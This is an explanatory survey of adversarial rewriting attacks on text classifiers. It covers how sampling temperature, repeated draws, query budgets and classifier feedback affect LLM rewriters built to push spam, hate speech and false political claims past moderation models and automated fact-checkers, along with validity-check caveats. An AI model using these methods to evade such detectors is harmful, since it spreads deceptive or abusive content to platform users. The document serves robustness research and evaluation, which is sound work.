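A language model given the same instruction and the same review twice will usually produce two different rewrites. For each token it writes, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling procedure converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. Temperature controls how often the draw picks a token other than the top-scoring one. It affects both how faithful a single rewrite is and how much an attacker gains by requesting another rewrite.

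### From scores to words

If token $i$ has the score $z_i$, its probability at temperature $T$ is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

This is the softmax function, with every score divided by $T$ first. Suppose a rewriter has produced "The story is thin, but I left the cinema" and only three tokens can come next. The scores are 4 for "happy", 2 for "cheerful" and 1 for "relieved".

| Temperature | "happy" | "cheerful" | "relieved" |
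|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 1.5 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.10 |

"Happy" is the most likely token at every temperature, because dividing all the scores by the same number doesn't change their order. But "relieved", which could mean the viewer was glad the film was over, goes from about one draw in 400 at a temperature of 0.5 to one in ten at 1.5. The differences also build up over a sentence. If ten tokens in a row had these scores, the chance of drawing the top token every time would be 81% at a temperature of 0.5, 18% at 1 and about 3% at 1.5.

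As the temperature grows without limit, all tokens become equally likely, and as it approaches zero, the most likely token's probability approaches 1 (Fursov, Zaytsev and colleagues, 2020, *Differentiable Language Model Adversarial Attacks on Categorical Sequence Classifiers*). When a user sets the temperature to 0, software normally uses greedy decoding, which always chooses the most likely token. In principle, this gives the same rewrite every time.

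Many systems also exclude unlikely tokens before drawing one. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) describes the two common methods. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the most likely tokens until their total probability exceeds a chosen value $p$. With $p = 0.95$ and the scores above, top-p sampling keeps only "happy" at a temperature of 0.5, adds "cheerful" at 1, and adds "relieved" at 1.5. Two attacks at a temperature of 1.5 can therefore produce quite different rewrites if their top-p settings differ.

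The temperature can change within a text. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), which tries to make a model repeat passages it has memorised, starts at a temperature of 10 and lowers it to 1 over the first 20 tokens. This gives varied openings, whereas a high temperature throughout would probably make the model depart from a memorised passage partway through. A rewriter could use the same schedule to begin a review in unusual ways and still finish it coherently.

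### The instruction sets the direction

An instruction such as "Make this review sound more negative" raises the model's scores for negative words. A higher temperature makes the rewrites more varied but doesn't steer them toward either label, because it moves probability toward all the low-scoring words, whether they are negative, positive or irrelevant.

*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) includes a task in which seven models predicted from a person's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000, then edited the description to change their own prediction. On average, 97% of the edits worked when the instruction set no limit on their size, but only 36% worked when it asked for the smallest edit that would succeed, because the models usually changed too little. The same trade-off between small edits and successful ones appeared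 when the researchers used a temperature of 1 instead of greedy decoding. Trying 20 rewordings of each instruction on one model made little difference, so the result depended more on what the instruction asked for than on its exact wording.

An attack can also rely on random variation alone, without steering the rewrites toward the opposite label. *A Differentiable Language Model Adversarial Attack on Text Classifiers* (Fursov, Zaytsev and colleagues, 2021) includes a baseline of this kind, SamplingFool, which gives the language model no instruction and no information about the classifier under attack. A masked language model, trained to fill in missing words, reads the sentence and scores every possible word for each position, and the attack samples a new sentence from those scores. The paper compares this to random search.

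They also built a directed version, DILMA, which adjusts the language model's weights for each text so that it produces sentences a substitute classifier misclassifies. The table shows the accuracy of the victim, a RoBERTa classifier, after each attack. PWWS is an older attack that replaces words with synonyms.

| Attack | News topics | User requests | Film reviews (SST-2) | Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) |
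|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 89% | 94% | 89% |
| PWWS | 93% | 74% | 78% | 79% |
| SamplingFool | 89% | 64% | 72% | 82% |
| DILMA | 82% | 57% | 57% | 77% |

Undirected sampling (SamplingFool) lowered accuracy more than PWWS did on three of the four datasets, and adding a direction lowered it further on all four. But SamplingFool tends to change more words. When Fursov and colleagues divided each success by the number of changed words, PWWS scored higher on every dataset except user requests.

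Some of these apparent errors are probably correct answers, because random sampling does nothing to preserve the original opinion. The directed version has this problem too. In one of the paper's examples, DILMA turns "flat, misguided comedy" into "witty and misguide good comedy", which most readers would call praise. The researchers asked crowd workers to label 200 SST-2 sentences altered by five attacks. For each attack, the workers' majority label matched the original only about 70% of the time.

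### One draw and the best of many

Suppose that each rewrite of a particular review has a probability $p$ of succeeding, and that the draws are independent. One draw fails with probability $1 - p$, and $k$ draws all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

With $p$ = 0.05 and $k$ = 10, all ten draws fail about 60% of the time, so the attack succeeds about 40% of the time.

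This calculation works for a single review, and using an average $p$ for a whole dataset can give the wrong answer. Suppose each draw has a 10% chance of success for half the reviews and no chance for the other half, so the average is still 5%. Ten draws succeed on 65% of the first half and none of the second, or only about 33% overall. The table adds two more cases.

| Chance of success per draw | 1 draw | 10 draws | 50 draws |
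|---|---|---|---|
| 5% for every review | 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 10% for half the reviews, 0% for the rest | 5% | 33% | 50% |
| 100% for one review in 20, 0% for the rest | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 3% for every review | 3% | 26% | 78% |

The same unevenness is why PromptAttack gained less from its nine edits than their separate success rates would suggest.

The third row describes greedy decoding, where repeated draws don't help because they all produce the same rewrite. At a higher temperature, the draws can differ. If raising the temperature moved the dataset from the third row to the fourth, the success rate for one draw would fall from 5% to 3%, while the rate for the best of ten would rise from 5% to 26%. Rewriting would work less often on the few reviews where the greedy rewrite always succeeded, but it would have a small chance of working on each of the others, where greedy decoding always failed.

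Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, observed a similar pattern in attacks that try to make a chat model comply with harmful requests. The temperature in their study is that of the model under attack, but the arithmetic is the same. They drew 49 responses to each of 100 prompts under each of 49 sampling settings. About 20% of individual responses counted as successes under most settings, and this rate changed clearly only at the highest temperatures. The chance of at least one success in 49 responses, however, rose with temperature. Many prompts became less likely to succeed on any one draw, but more of them rose from a probability of almost zero.

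The number of responses sampled can matter more than the attack itself. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a paper that compared one method's best of 392 responses with another method's single response. A prompt with a 1% chance of success per response has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

A high temperature also makes each rewrite less likely to keep the original meaning, because a single badly chosen word can change the opinion. If each token in a 40-token review has a 0.2% chance of altering the meaning, about 92% of the rewrites will keep it. If a higher temperature raises that chance to 1%, only about 67% will. At the same temperature, a longer review is more likely to change meaning because it has more tokens that could alter it.

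An attacker who draws many rewrites can discard these failures if the check on meaning recognises them, but each extra draw is another chance for a bad rewrite to pass. With a good selection rule, the final text can be closer to the original than a greedy rewrite. In the 2020 version of DILMA, Fursov and colleagues compared taking the most probable words with sampling them. The attack produced several candidate sentences and, among those that fooled the substitute classifier, kept the one with the fewest changes. On one set of film reviews, sampling reduced the average number of changed words from 2.62 to 1.97. It also improved the score for success per changed word on all four text datasets.

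### What direct tests have found

Experiments that vary only the rewriter's temperature are hard to find. The clearest is a small test by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *MACRO*, a paper on generating counterfactual texts in several languages. Two small open models each edited English sentences to change their topic to a requested one, such as from sport to health. Each model was also the victim classifier for its own edited sentences. The researchers drew ten rewrites per sentence at three temperatures.

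| Rewriter | Temperature | Prediction changed | Requested label reached | Distinct rewrites out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.7 | 89.8% | 12.6% | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.1 | 89.0% | 14.8% | 5.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.5 | 89.8% | 14.8% | 6.5 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.7 | 62.0% | 53.0% | 7.0 |
| Gemma3-4B | 1.1 | 59.2% | 52.4% | 8.5 |
| Gemma3-4B | 1.5 | 57.8% | 52.4% | 9.0 |

The success rates hardly moved, while the number of distinct rewrites rose steadily. Wang and colleagues conclude that temperature mainly affects how many different candidates there are to choose from. That number could rise more with Qwen3-4B, which at a temperature of 0.7 produced fewer than four different rewrites in ten attempts.

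In the paper's full experiment, which covered seven languages at a temperature of 1.1, at least one of the ten rewrites changed the prediction for about 92% of the texts. Repetition may have caused some of the failures for Qwen3-4B, which produced an average of 8.1 distinct rewrites for the texts where at least one worked and 4.5 for those where all ten failed. A higher temperature might have prevented those failures. For Gemma3-12B, the two averages were almost the same, at 9.8 and 9.6, so the texts it failed on were probably just difficult to change.

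The instruction asked for counterfactual texts, so many of the changed predictions were probably correct, and the results reveal little about a victim's mistakes.

*Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (Bethany, Choo and colleagues, 2026) has the best-documented temperature schedule in an actual attack. GPT-4o rewrites political claims to mislead automated fact-checkers, with up to ten attempts per claim. The temperature is 1.0 for the first five attempts, then rises by 0.1 per attempt, reaching 1.5 on the tenth. The increase is meant to add variety once more conventional rewrites have failed.

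The researchers tuned this schedule on 50 claims. A fixed temperature of 1.2 and a steady increase from 1.0 gave similar but slightly lower success rates. Each claim changes the success rate by two percentage points, so one or two lucky rewrites could account for a slight difference. The tuned schedule also averages 1.15 over the ten attempts, which is close to the fixed temperature of 1.2.

The schedule had little chance to affect the main experiment either. In the full version of the attack, 60% to 75% of the successes came within the first four attempts, which all used a temperature of 1.0. Later attempts also used revised instructions, so their successes cannot be attributed to temperature alone.

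Fursov and colleagues chose higher temperatures for the 2020 version of DILMA. They tried values from 1 to 2, and their best settings on the text datasets used 1.5 or 1.8. These results don't isolate the effect of sampling temperature, because other settings varied at the same time and DILMA also uses the temperature to compute gradients, where it has a different role. The researchers also selected the settings by changed predictions per changed word, without checking whether the true label stayed the same, so a temperature that often reversed a text's opinion with a single word would score very well.

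Evidence from ordinary text generation also suggests that temperature has a modest effect. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B wrote documents from the same 1,000 prompts at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0. A classifier that detects machine-written text became slightly less accurate as the temperature rose, but vocabulary variety remained its most useful feature at all three settings. The model wrote new documents instead of rewriting existing ones, so these results are only a rough guide to how temperature would affect an attack.

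None of these experiments had people check the true labels separately at each temperature, so it is unclear how much of any gain from a higher temperature comes from valid successes. One inexpensive way to find out would be to assign temperatures at random, as the 2026 deception study did for each of its 330 statements, and compare how often readers find the meaning unchanged at each temperature.

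### When the victim samples too

A victim model that generates its answer as text, like those Sultana and colleagues attack, can also have a sampling temperature, as the rewriter does. BERT-type classifiers normally don't need one, because they output the label with the highest score.

Sampling tends to make this kind of classifier less accurate. *Beyond Labels* (2024) tested two 7-billion-parameter models at five temperatures from 0.1 to 1.9, and both were most accurate at 0.1. *Are You Sure?* (2023) studied how models respond when a user challenges their answer. Accuracy before the challenge fell by about 10% at temperatures of 1.8 and 2.0, and the further drop after the challenge was larger at higher temperatures.

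If the victim model samples its labels, an attack can appear to succeed even when the attacker changes nothing. Suppose the victim labels a positive review correctly 95% of the time. An attacker who submits the original review ten times has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95^10) of getting "negative" at least once. An attack that stops at the first wrong label would count that as a success, even though the error came from the victim's randomness.

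This randomness may be small for most texts. Mayne and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 70B on the income task at a temperature of 1, with 50 versions of the question. Its predictions were stable except in a narrow region around the point where the label switched. Of the edits that had originally failed to change the prediction, 91.4% failed under all 50 versions. But attacks that stop as soon as the label changes tend to produce texts in that region, so their successes are the results most likely to change on a second run.

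Greedy decoding removes this source of error if the victim model supports it. Otherwise, researchers can classify each rewrite several times and use the majority label. They can also submit the original text as many times as the attack submits rewrites, to see how many apparent successes occur without an attack.

### Replicating and reporting a sampled attack

Some commercial models do not let users choose the temperature. Mayne and colleagues ran six of their seven models at 0 but had to run OpenAI's o3 at 1, the only value it allowed. Researchers using such a model as the rewriter could not repeat the temperature schedule of Bethany and colleagues or compare sampled rewrites with greedy ones. The restriction varies between models, so researchers need to check the exact version they plan to use.

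When users cannot turn off the randomness, individual rewrites will differ between runs, so a replication has to compare success rates over repeated runs. It also helps to know in advance how much a result depends on temperature. *Uncovering the Tells* (2026) checks this for a method that tests whether a model saw particular texts in training. The method works best with greedy decoding, but the paper also tests it at temperatures up to 1 in case greedy decoding is unavailable. Performance fell only from 0.811 to 0.771, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

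The calculations and experiments above suggest several rules for reporting a sampled attack:

- Give the temperature and any top-p or top-k limit for both the rewriter and the victim, including changes between attempts. If the provider fixes or hides a setting, say so and name the model version.
- Report the success rate for one draw as well as for the best of $k$, and state whether the attack stops at its first success.
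- Allow competing attacks the same number of draws. Include a baseline that simply repeats one fixed instruction, so that readers can see what the more elaborate method adds.
- Choose the temperature on separate texts, and use valid successes to choose it.
- Run the whole attack more than once. Bethany and colleagues note that their confidence intervals reflect the limited number of claims but not the randomness of the rewriter.
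- Publish every rewrite, including failures and duplicates.

The last rule lets other researchers test the same rewrites on a new victim, even after the original rewriter is no longer available. It also lets them calculate the success rate for fewer draws. If $c$ of the $n$ saved rewrites of a review succeed, the chance that a random selection of $k$ contains at least one success is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

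For example, if one rewrite out of 20 succeeds, a random selection of ten will include it half the time. The average of this figure over all the reviews estimates the best-of-ten success rate. Putting 1/20 into the earlier formula would give 40% instead. This method gives too low an answer on average, because so few rewrites give only a noisy estimate of $p$.

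## How feedback from the classifier guides the rewriting

An attacker who can query the victim classifier does not have to rely on a single guess. Most attacks of this kind repeat four steps:

1. The rewriter produces a new version of the text.
2. A validity check compares the new version with the original and rejects it if the meaning seems to have changed.
3. The attacker submits the version to the victim, which uses up one query.
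4. If the victim still gives the correct label, the rewriter tries again, usually with some information about the failed attempt.

The loop ends when a version passes the check and the classifier gives it the wrong label, or when the attack reaches its query budget, the maximum number of times it may query the classifier.

Feedback shows the attacker when to stop, and it may also make the next attempt better. If attempt $t$ succeeds with probability $p_t$ after all the earlier ones have failed, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

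$$1 - \prod_{t=1}^{k} (1 - p_t).$$

In the earlier example, a fixed 5% chance of success per attempt gave a 40% chance over ten attempts. If each revision raised the chance by one percentage point, from 5% on the first attempt to 14% on the tenth, the attack would succeed 63% of the time. Revising would therefore add 23 percentage points. Comparing ten revised attempts with a single attempt would greatly overstate this gain, because it would include the benefit of simply trying more times.

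An attacker learns more from a failed attempt if the classifier returns a score, which shows how close the attempt came to changing the label, than if it returns only the label.

### Assembling small edits by score

*Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024) presents TREPAT, an attack on classifiers that detect unreliable content, such as propaganda and false claims. TREPAT uses the classifier's scores to search through small edits.

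TREPAT first splits the text into sentences or long phrases, because small language models tend to leave things out when they rephrase a long passage. The rewriter then produces five rephrasings of each fragment. A rephrasing usually changes more than is needed to change the label, so TREPAT compares it with the original and separates the differences into individual edits. Suppose the rewriter turns "The plot is thin, but I left the cinema happy" into "The story is weak, but I walked out of the cinema happy". That makes three edits: "plot" to "story", "thin" to "weak", and "left" to "walked out of". If the third alone changes the label, TREPAT can leave out the other two.

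Longer texts have too many possible combinations of edits to test them all, so TREPAT uses beam search. It first tries each edit on its own and keeps the five versions that most reduce the victim classifier's score for the original label. It then adds another edit to each of the five and again keeps the best five. If the edits run out, the rewriter rephrases the best version so far and the search continues.

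Przybyła and colleagues allowed 50 queries per text, because they estimated that social media sites let a user post between 10 and 100 times a day. They compared the full method with a simpler one that submits whole rephrasings, and with BERT-ATTACK, an older attack that replaces single words. The table gives the share of texts for which a BERT victim changed its decision. The figure in brackets is the average similarity of the successful rewrites to the originals, scored from 0 to 1 by a trained model.

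| Task and average length | BERT-ATTACK | Whole rephrasings | Assembled edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda, 24 words | 34.6% (0.72) | 56.3% (0.54) | 38.7% (0.71) |
| Fact-checking, 41 words | 30.9% (0.76) | 64.4% (0.73) | 44.4% (0.82) |
| Rumours, 320 words | 5.3% (0.53) | 17.1% (0.69) | 14.2% (0.87) |
| Partisan news, 709 words | 0% | 30.0% (0.90) | 18.5% (0.94) |

Whole rephrasings changed more decisions than assembled edits on every task, but the successful texts were less like the originals. On fact-checking, assembling the edits raised the similarity from 0.73 to 0.82 and lowered the success rate from 64% to 44%. Some of the lost successes may have changed the claim, which would make the gap in valid successes smaller than 20 points. On propaganda, a similarity of 0.54 suggests that many of the whole rephrasings differed a lot from the original sentence.

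BERT-ATTACK failed on every news article because, like TextFooler, it deletes each word in turn to find the important ones, and 50 queries are too few to get through a 709-word article. A modified version that picked words at random succeeded on 11% of the articles. The ranking of attacks therefore depends on the query budget. TREPAT did better than the word-replacement attacks with between 10 and 100 queries, but with 250 queries one of those attacks, BeamAttack, did better than TREPAT.

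Many attacks succeeded early. On fact-checking, whole rephrasings used an average of 25 queries per text, including failures. If every failure used all 50 allowed queries, the successes averaged about 12. The same calculation gives 13 for assembled edits.

A larger classifier was not reliably harder to fool. When Przybyła and colleagues attacked Gemma 7B instead of the much smaller BERT, the success rate of rephrasing the whole text fell from 64% to 55% on fact-checking but rose from 56% to 75% on propaganda detection.

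TREPAT needs the victim classifier's score, such as "27% credible", but a moderation system would normally show its users only the decision. Przybyła and colleagues chose to require the score so that a platform can test its own classifier with the tool but an outsider cannot readily use it against someone else's.

### Explaining the label and trying again

Sultana and colleagues designed two attacks that need only the classifier's label and run for up to eight rounds each. In the simpler one, StaDec (Static Deceptor), a language model rewrites the text, and a model then rates the similarity of the two versions from 1 to 10 in a separate request. If the attempt fails, the rewriter receives a fixed message stating whether the label changed and whether the similarity was high enough.

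DyDec, the Dynamic Deceptor, adds two roles. The first explains why the text might have received its label, for instance because it contains a suspicious offer. The second turns that explanation into a new instruction for the rewriter, specific to that text. If the rewrite fails, both roles run again and take the failed version into account. In the main experiment, a single model filled every role, including that of the victim classifier, with a different prompt for each.

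The researchers took spam, hate speech, severely toxic comments and false political statements, and tried to get each text classified as harmless or true. They used about 100 texts per task, and 300 for the second spam collection. The table gives the attack success rate when GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B each attacked itself, with PromptAttack for comparison.

| Task | GPT-4o: PromptAttack | GPT-4o: StaDec | GPT-4o: DyDec | Llama: PromptAttack | Llama: StaDec | Llama: DyDec |
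|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 1.0% | 25.3% | 51.5% | 0% | 74.0% | 63.5% |
| Other spam | 0% | 44.1% | 47.4% | 0% | 75.4% | 61.3% |
| Hate speech | 0% | 92.0% | 96.8% | 1.1% | 89.7% | 98.9% |
| Toxic comments | 0% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 0% | 60.0% | 86.0% |
| False statements | 1.2% | 63.1% | 65.5% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

On GPT-4o, DyDec cost an average of 7 cents per text and StaDec 1.5 cents. DyDec did clearly better on text-message spam, but its advantage on the other four tasks was at most five percentage points, which is within the margin of error for samples of this size. Against Llama, StaDec did better on both kinds of spam. Sultana and colleagues inspected StaDec's successful spam messages against Llama and found that many were short fragments of the originals, which Llama had nonetheless rated as similar.

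The figures for hate speech and toxic comments also need caution. In the paper's examples, DyDec instructs the rewriter to remove the offensive language that the label describes, so the new label is probably correct for some of the rewrites.

PromptAttack almost never worked in Sultana and colleagues' tests, although the same version had fooled GPT-3.5 on 48% of texts. They had even removed its similarity filters, which should have made success easier. Each nonzero figure in PromptAttack's columns corresponds to about one text.

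Part of the fall must come from the choice of texts. Sultana and colleagues picked strong cases, such as statements that fact-checkers had rated "Pants on Fire", and a stray character or a synonym will not make those look true. The original tests included film reviews and sentence pairs, where the right answer is often less obvious. GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B are also much better at interpreting text than GPT-3.5, and small changes to the wording cause them fewer errors.

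Feedback alone cannot explain why StaDec and DyDec succeeded and PromptAttack failed. PromptAttack had nine tries at each text, one more than the others. The bigger difference is probably how much the rewriter could change, since seven of PromptAttack's nine instructions allow changes to only a few words or characters, while the newer attacks let the rewriter rewrite the whole message. DyDec also had considerable success on its first attempt, before it received any feedback about a failed rewrite.

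### Ten queries against a fact-checker

Bethany and colleagues come closest to measuring how much revision improves an attack. They attack complete fact-checking systems, which search for evidence about a political claim and then judge whether it is true. The attacker sees only the verdict and can query the system up to ten times per claim.

One agent (a language model with a fixed role) rewrites the claim. If the attempt fails, a second agent reads it and revises the first agent's instructions. To count as a success, a rewrite must also pass four automatic checks: two measure similarity, one uses GPT-4o to judge whether the central assertion is unchanged, and one assesses grammar and readability. The attack queries the classifier even about rewrites that fail these checks, so some of the ten queries are used on texts that could not have succeeded.

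The researchers ran three versions of the attack. In the first, the instruction never changes. In the second, an agent revises the instruction but sees only the latest attempt. In the third, the agent sees all the attempts. The table also includes each system's accuracy on the original claims.

| Fact-checker | Original accuracy | Fixed instruction | Revised from last attempt | Revised from all attempts |
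|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 86.2% | 14.6% | 18.1% | 20.0% |
| ICL | 71.2% | 20.1% | 25.0% | 30.4% |
| Verifact | 82.4% | 35.9% | 39.6% | 40.3% |
| ClaimBuster | 61.0% | 95.0% | 93.1% | 97.0% |

Perplexity is a commercial model with live web search. ICL and Verifact are research systems that combine Google searches with a language model. Against these three modern systems, the full attack, which revises its instruction, succeeded on 19.95% to 40.34% of claims. A version that rewrote each claim up to ten times under a fixed instruction succeeded on 14.55% to 35.92%, or between two thirds and nine tenths of the full attack's success rate on the same system. Revising the instruction added 4.4 points for Verifact, 5.4 for Perplexity and 10.2 for ICL. The gain for Verifact is about as large as the margin of error on its result.

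Bethany and colleagues argue that revision helps most against the systems that are hardest to fool. But Perplexity was the hardest to fool, and revision gained only about half as many points against it as against ICL. With only three systems, any such pattern could be a coincidence.

It is also unclear what the revising agent learned. Until an attack succeeds, the verdict is always the same, so the agent has only the failed texts and the results of the four checks. It might have found wording that exposed a weakness in the fact-checker, or just as well instructions that produced fewer rewrites with the wrong meaning, leaving more of the ten queries for texts that could count. Reporting how often the rewrites passed the checks in each version would help distinguish these explanations.

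Almost any rewording made ClaimBuster, an older system, fail. It finds evidence by matching words, so it often answered "not enough information" when a claim was reworded, which the researchers counted as an error.

All four fact-checkers were weak to begin with. About 85% of the claims in the collection are false, so a program that called every claim false would have been more accurate than all of them except Perplexity.

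### Selection without revision

An attacker can gain a great deal from feedback just by using it to choose among finished rewrites. In *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026) had a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, rewrite each claim in 15 ways, each based on a persuasion technique known from propaganda. They compared an attacker who picks a rewrite at random with one who tries all 15 and keeps whichever gets the highest score for the wrong verdict.

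The attacked classifiers were RoBERTa and two language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, all trained for fact-checking and given the correct evidence. On FEVER, a standard collection of claims based on Wikipedia, choosing a rewrite at random lowered accuracy by at most 17.9 percentage points. Choosing the worst of the 15 rewrites lowered it to between 13% and 16%. Both attackers chose from the same rewrites, so the difference comes entirely from selection.

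*Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* reports the gains step by step. The statements were true and invented personal stories, and the classifier under attack was ModernBERT, a recent relative of BERT. The table shows the results for Llama 3.3, the most successful of the three rewriters, and for people given the same task.

| Condition | Invented stories labelled true | True stories labelled invented |
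|---|---|---|
| Plain paraphrase, one attempt | 35.4% | 0.8% |
| Instruction to mislead, first attempt | 53.8% | 0% |
| Instruction to mislead, up to ten attempts with feedback | 90.6% | 4.2% |
| Human attackers, up to ten attempts with feedback | 52.7% | 52.2% |

More than a third of the invented stories passed as true after an ordinary paraphrase with no instruction to mislead. Adding that instruction raised the success rate by 18 points, and further attempts with feedback raised it by another 37. Those 37 points are not necessarily due to the feedback. If every story had a 53.8% chance of passing on each attempt, three independent attempts would succeed 90% of the time. Some stories were surely harder than others, so three would not have been enough in practice, but the experiment did not test ten attempts without feedback. The iFlip experiments on counterfactual texts did test repeated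 attempts without feedback, which worked almost as well on film reviews as the versions with feedback.

As the right-hand column of the table shows, ten rounds of labels and confidence scores hardly helped Llama make true stories sound invented, although people with the same feedback succeeded half the time. Llama added the kind of detail that the classifier associates with truth and used fewer words about thinking whether it was trying to make a story sound true or invented, while people changed these features in opposite directions depending on the goal. A feedback loop can only select from what the rewriter produces, and Llama seldom produced a convincing imitation of a lie. If the researchers had tested only the change from true to invented, the classifier would have seemed almost immune to Llama's rewriting.

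### Query budgets in practice

These query limits are very small by earlier standards. TextFooler needed thousands of queries for a long news article, while the limit was 50 for TREPAT, ten for Bethany and colleagues, and eight for StaDec and DyDec. An attacker who can send only a few messages before a platform blocks the account could work within the smaller limits.

The newer attacks have smaller query limits, but these count only requests to the victim. Each round also calls language models to rewrite the text, check it and sometimes revise the instruction. Bethany and colleagues put the total for their attack at 30 to 50 cents and 45 to 90 seconds per claim. They estimate that stopping after five queries would find most of the vulnerable claims at half the cost, and that going beyond ten would add less than two percentage points.

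The count can also leave out information the attacker has. When GPT-4o attacks itself through DyDec, the model that assigned the label also explains it, which an outsider who sees only "spam" or "not spam" would not have. Sultana and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which Llama 3 70B was only the victim and GPT-4o handled every other step. DyDec's success rate ranged from 48% on the second spam collection to 93% on hate speech, lower on all five tasks than when Llama attacked itself. For false statements, it fell from 100% to 61%. GPT-4o was also the stricter judge of similarity, so part of the drop may come from a better validity check and not from the loss of inside information.

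An attacker may not need to query the target classifier at all. Sultana and colleagues saved DyDec's successful texts and submitted them to classifiers that had not been used in the attack, which mislabelled between 68% and 100% of the texts. As with PromptAttack, some texts may have succeeded against every model because their true label had changed. For texts whose true label had not changed, limiting queries gives little protection, because the attacker can do all the trial and error on another model.

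*DECEIVE-AFC* (2026) also reports that attacks transfer between systems. It uses agents to rewrite claims to mislead fact-checkers that search the web, with limits meant to preserve the factual content.

### Newer victims

The models attacked in this research are several generations behind those in use at the end of 2026. GPT-4o, for example, appeared in 2024. *OASIS*, published in August 2026, combines existing label-only attacks into sequences but still tests them on two older models, DistilBERT and Qwen2.5. *Training-Free versus Training-Based Intent Classification in LLMs* has the most recent target in the rewriting experiments, GPT-5, but its rewriter disguised the mathematics problems in a single pass, with no feedback. There seem to be no published results for a feedback loop aimed at the models of late 2026.

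Extrapolating from the older results to current models would be risky. PromptAttack's success rate fell from about half to almost zero from one generation of victim models to the next, but StaDec and DyDec then did well against the same newer models. A current model would presumably classify text better than GPT-4o, but an attacker could also use a current model to do the rewriting.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how steady current models are when a question changes slightly. It tested 18 models on 544 questions, in groups of four close variants, that people find easy, such as counting objects in a picture or putting a short list in order. Unlike in an attack on a classifier, nobody searched for wording that would mislead the model being tested, most of the questions do not involve classification, and a variant may have a different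 correct answer from the original.

Each model answered every question six times. The researchers used these answers to estimate how often the model would get all four variants right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
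| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |

Most of the problems came from pictures. On groups of text-only questions, the nine best models were right all 16 times in 83% to 97% of cases.

GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of tries, and it answered correctly 16 times in a row on 92.4% of questions. If its errors were spread evenly over the questions, the second figure would be only about 70%, so the errors are concentrated on a few questions that the model gets wrong almost every time. Resubmitting the same text would rarely produce a new mistake, so an attacker would have to find wording that causes one. GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, often gave both right and wrong answers to the same question, and an attacker might get a wrong label from a model like that just by resubmitting the text.

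A model can fail on one variant of a question and still answer the others correctly. Among the 12 best models, when a group of four variants contained any error, usually only one of the four was affected. Different models also tended to fail on the same variant. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same question and made few mistakes on the other three. If classification errors are distributed in the same way, searching through many rewrites could find failures that a few test paraphrases would miss, and some of those failures would also occur in other models.

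Kelly and colleagues also found errors of the opposite kind. In about 8% of wrong answers, the model treated a false premise as true or gave the usual solution to a familiar puzzle even though a detail had changed. The review classifier made a similar error when it still labeled a review "positive" after the text said the viewer was "happy to leave the cinema".

The scores could understate or overstate robustness. The researchers kept a variant only if at least one of seven mostly older models had failed on it, so the questions are harder for language models than ordinary questions. But an attacker with a query budget would keep searching for wording that defeats the particular model under attack, which four fixed variants do not test.

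## Checking whether a rewrite has changed the true label

When a rewrite changes the classifier's prediction, researchers still have to check that the text's true label is the same. They count the words that changed, compare the two texts with a similarity score, or ask another language model or people to judge. Each of these checks can pass a text whose true label has changed, and an attack that makes many attempts has many chances to find one.

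### What unnoticed label changes do to the score

Suppose a classifier labels 100 inputs correctly and an attack appears to succeed on 60 of them, but readers find that the classifier's new label is correct for 24 of the 60 rewrites. At most 36 successes are then valid, and fewer if some of those 36 texts are too garbled or ambiguous to have a clear label.

Label changes also put a ceiling on what a good classifier can score. Let $q$ be the share of rewrites whose true label differs from the original's. A perfect classifier gives every rewrite its true label. If the tally keeps the old labels, it marks the perfect classifier wrong on exactly the texts that changed, so

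$$\text{measured accuracy of a perfect classifier} = 1 - q.$$

If the other 40 rewrites in the example kept their labels, $q$ is 0.24 and a perfect classifier would score 76% on these texts. The victim scored 40%, and the 36-point gap matches the 36 valid successes. A classifier that scores above $1 - q$ has missed some of the label changes.

Old labels also make classifiers look more alike than they are. With two possible labels, a classifier that is right about a share $a$ of the rewrites, whether or not their label changed, has a measured accuracy of

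$$a(1-q) + (1-a)q = q + a(1-2q).$$

With $q$ = 0.24, a real difference of ten percentage points between two classifiers shrinks to about five.

### Similarity scores and the word "not"

The simplest check limits the share of words that an attack may change. Adding "not" to "The acting is good" in a 40-word review changes only 2.5% of the words, so a limit strict enough to exclude that change would also exclude nearly every paraphrase.

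A very small edit can change a classifier's prediction without changing the true label. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a reviewer who advises readers to "skip the film" and buy the soundtrack. Changing "film" to "films" switched BERT's prediction from negative to positive. Inserting "not" is an equally small edit by word count, but it can reverse the true label.

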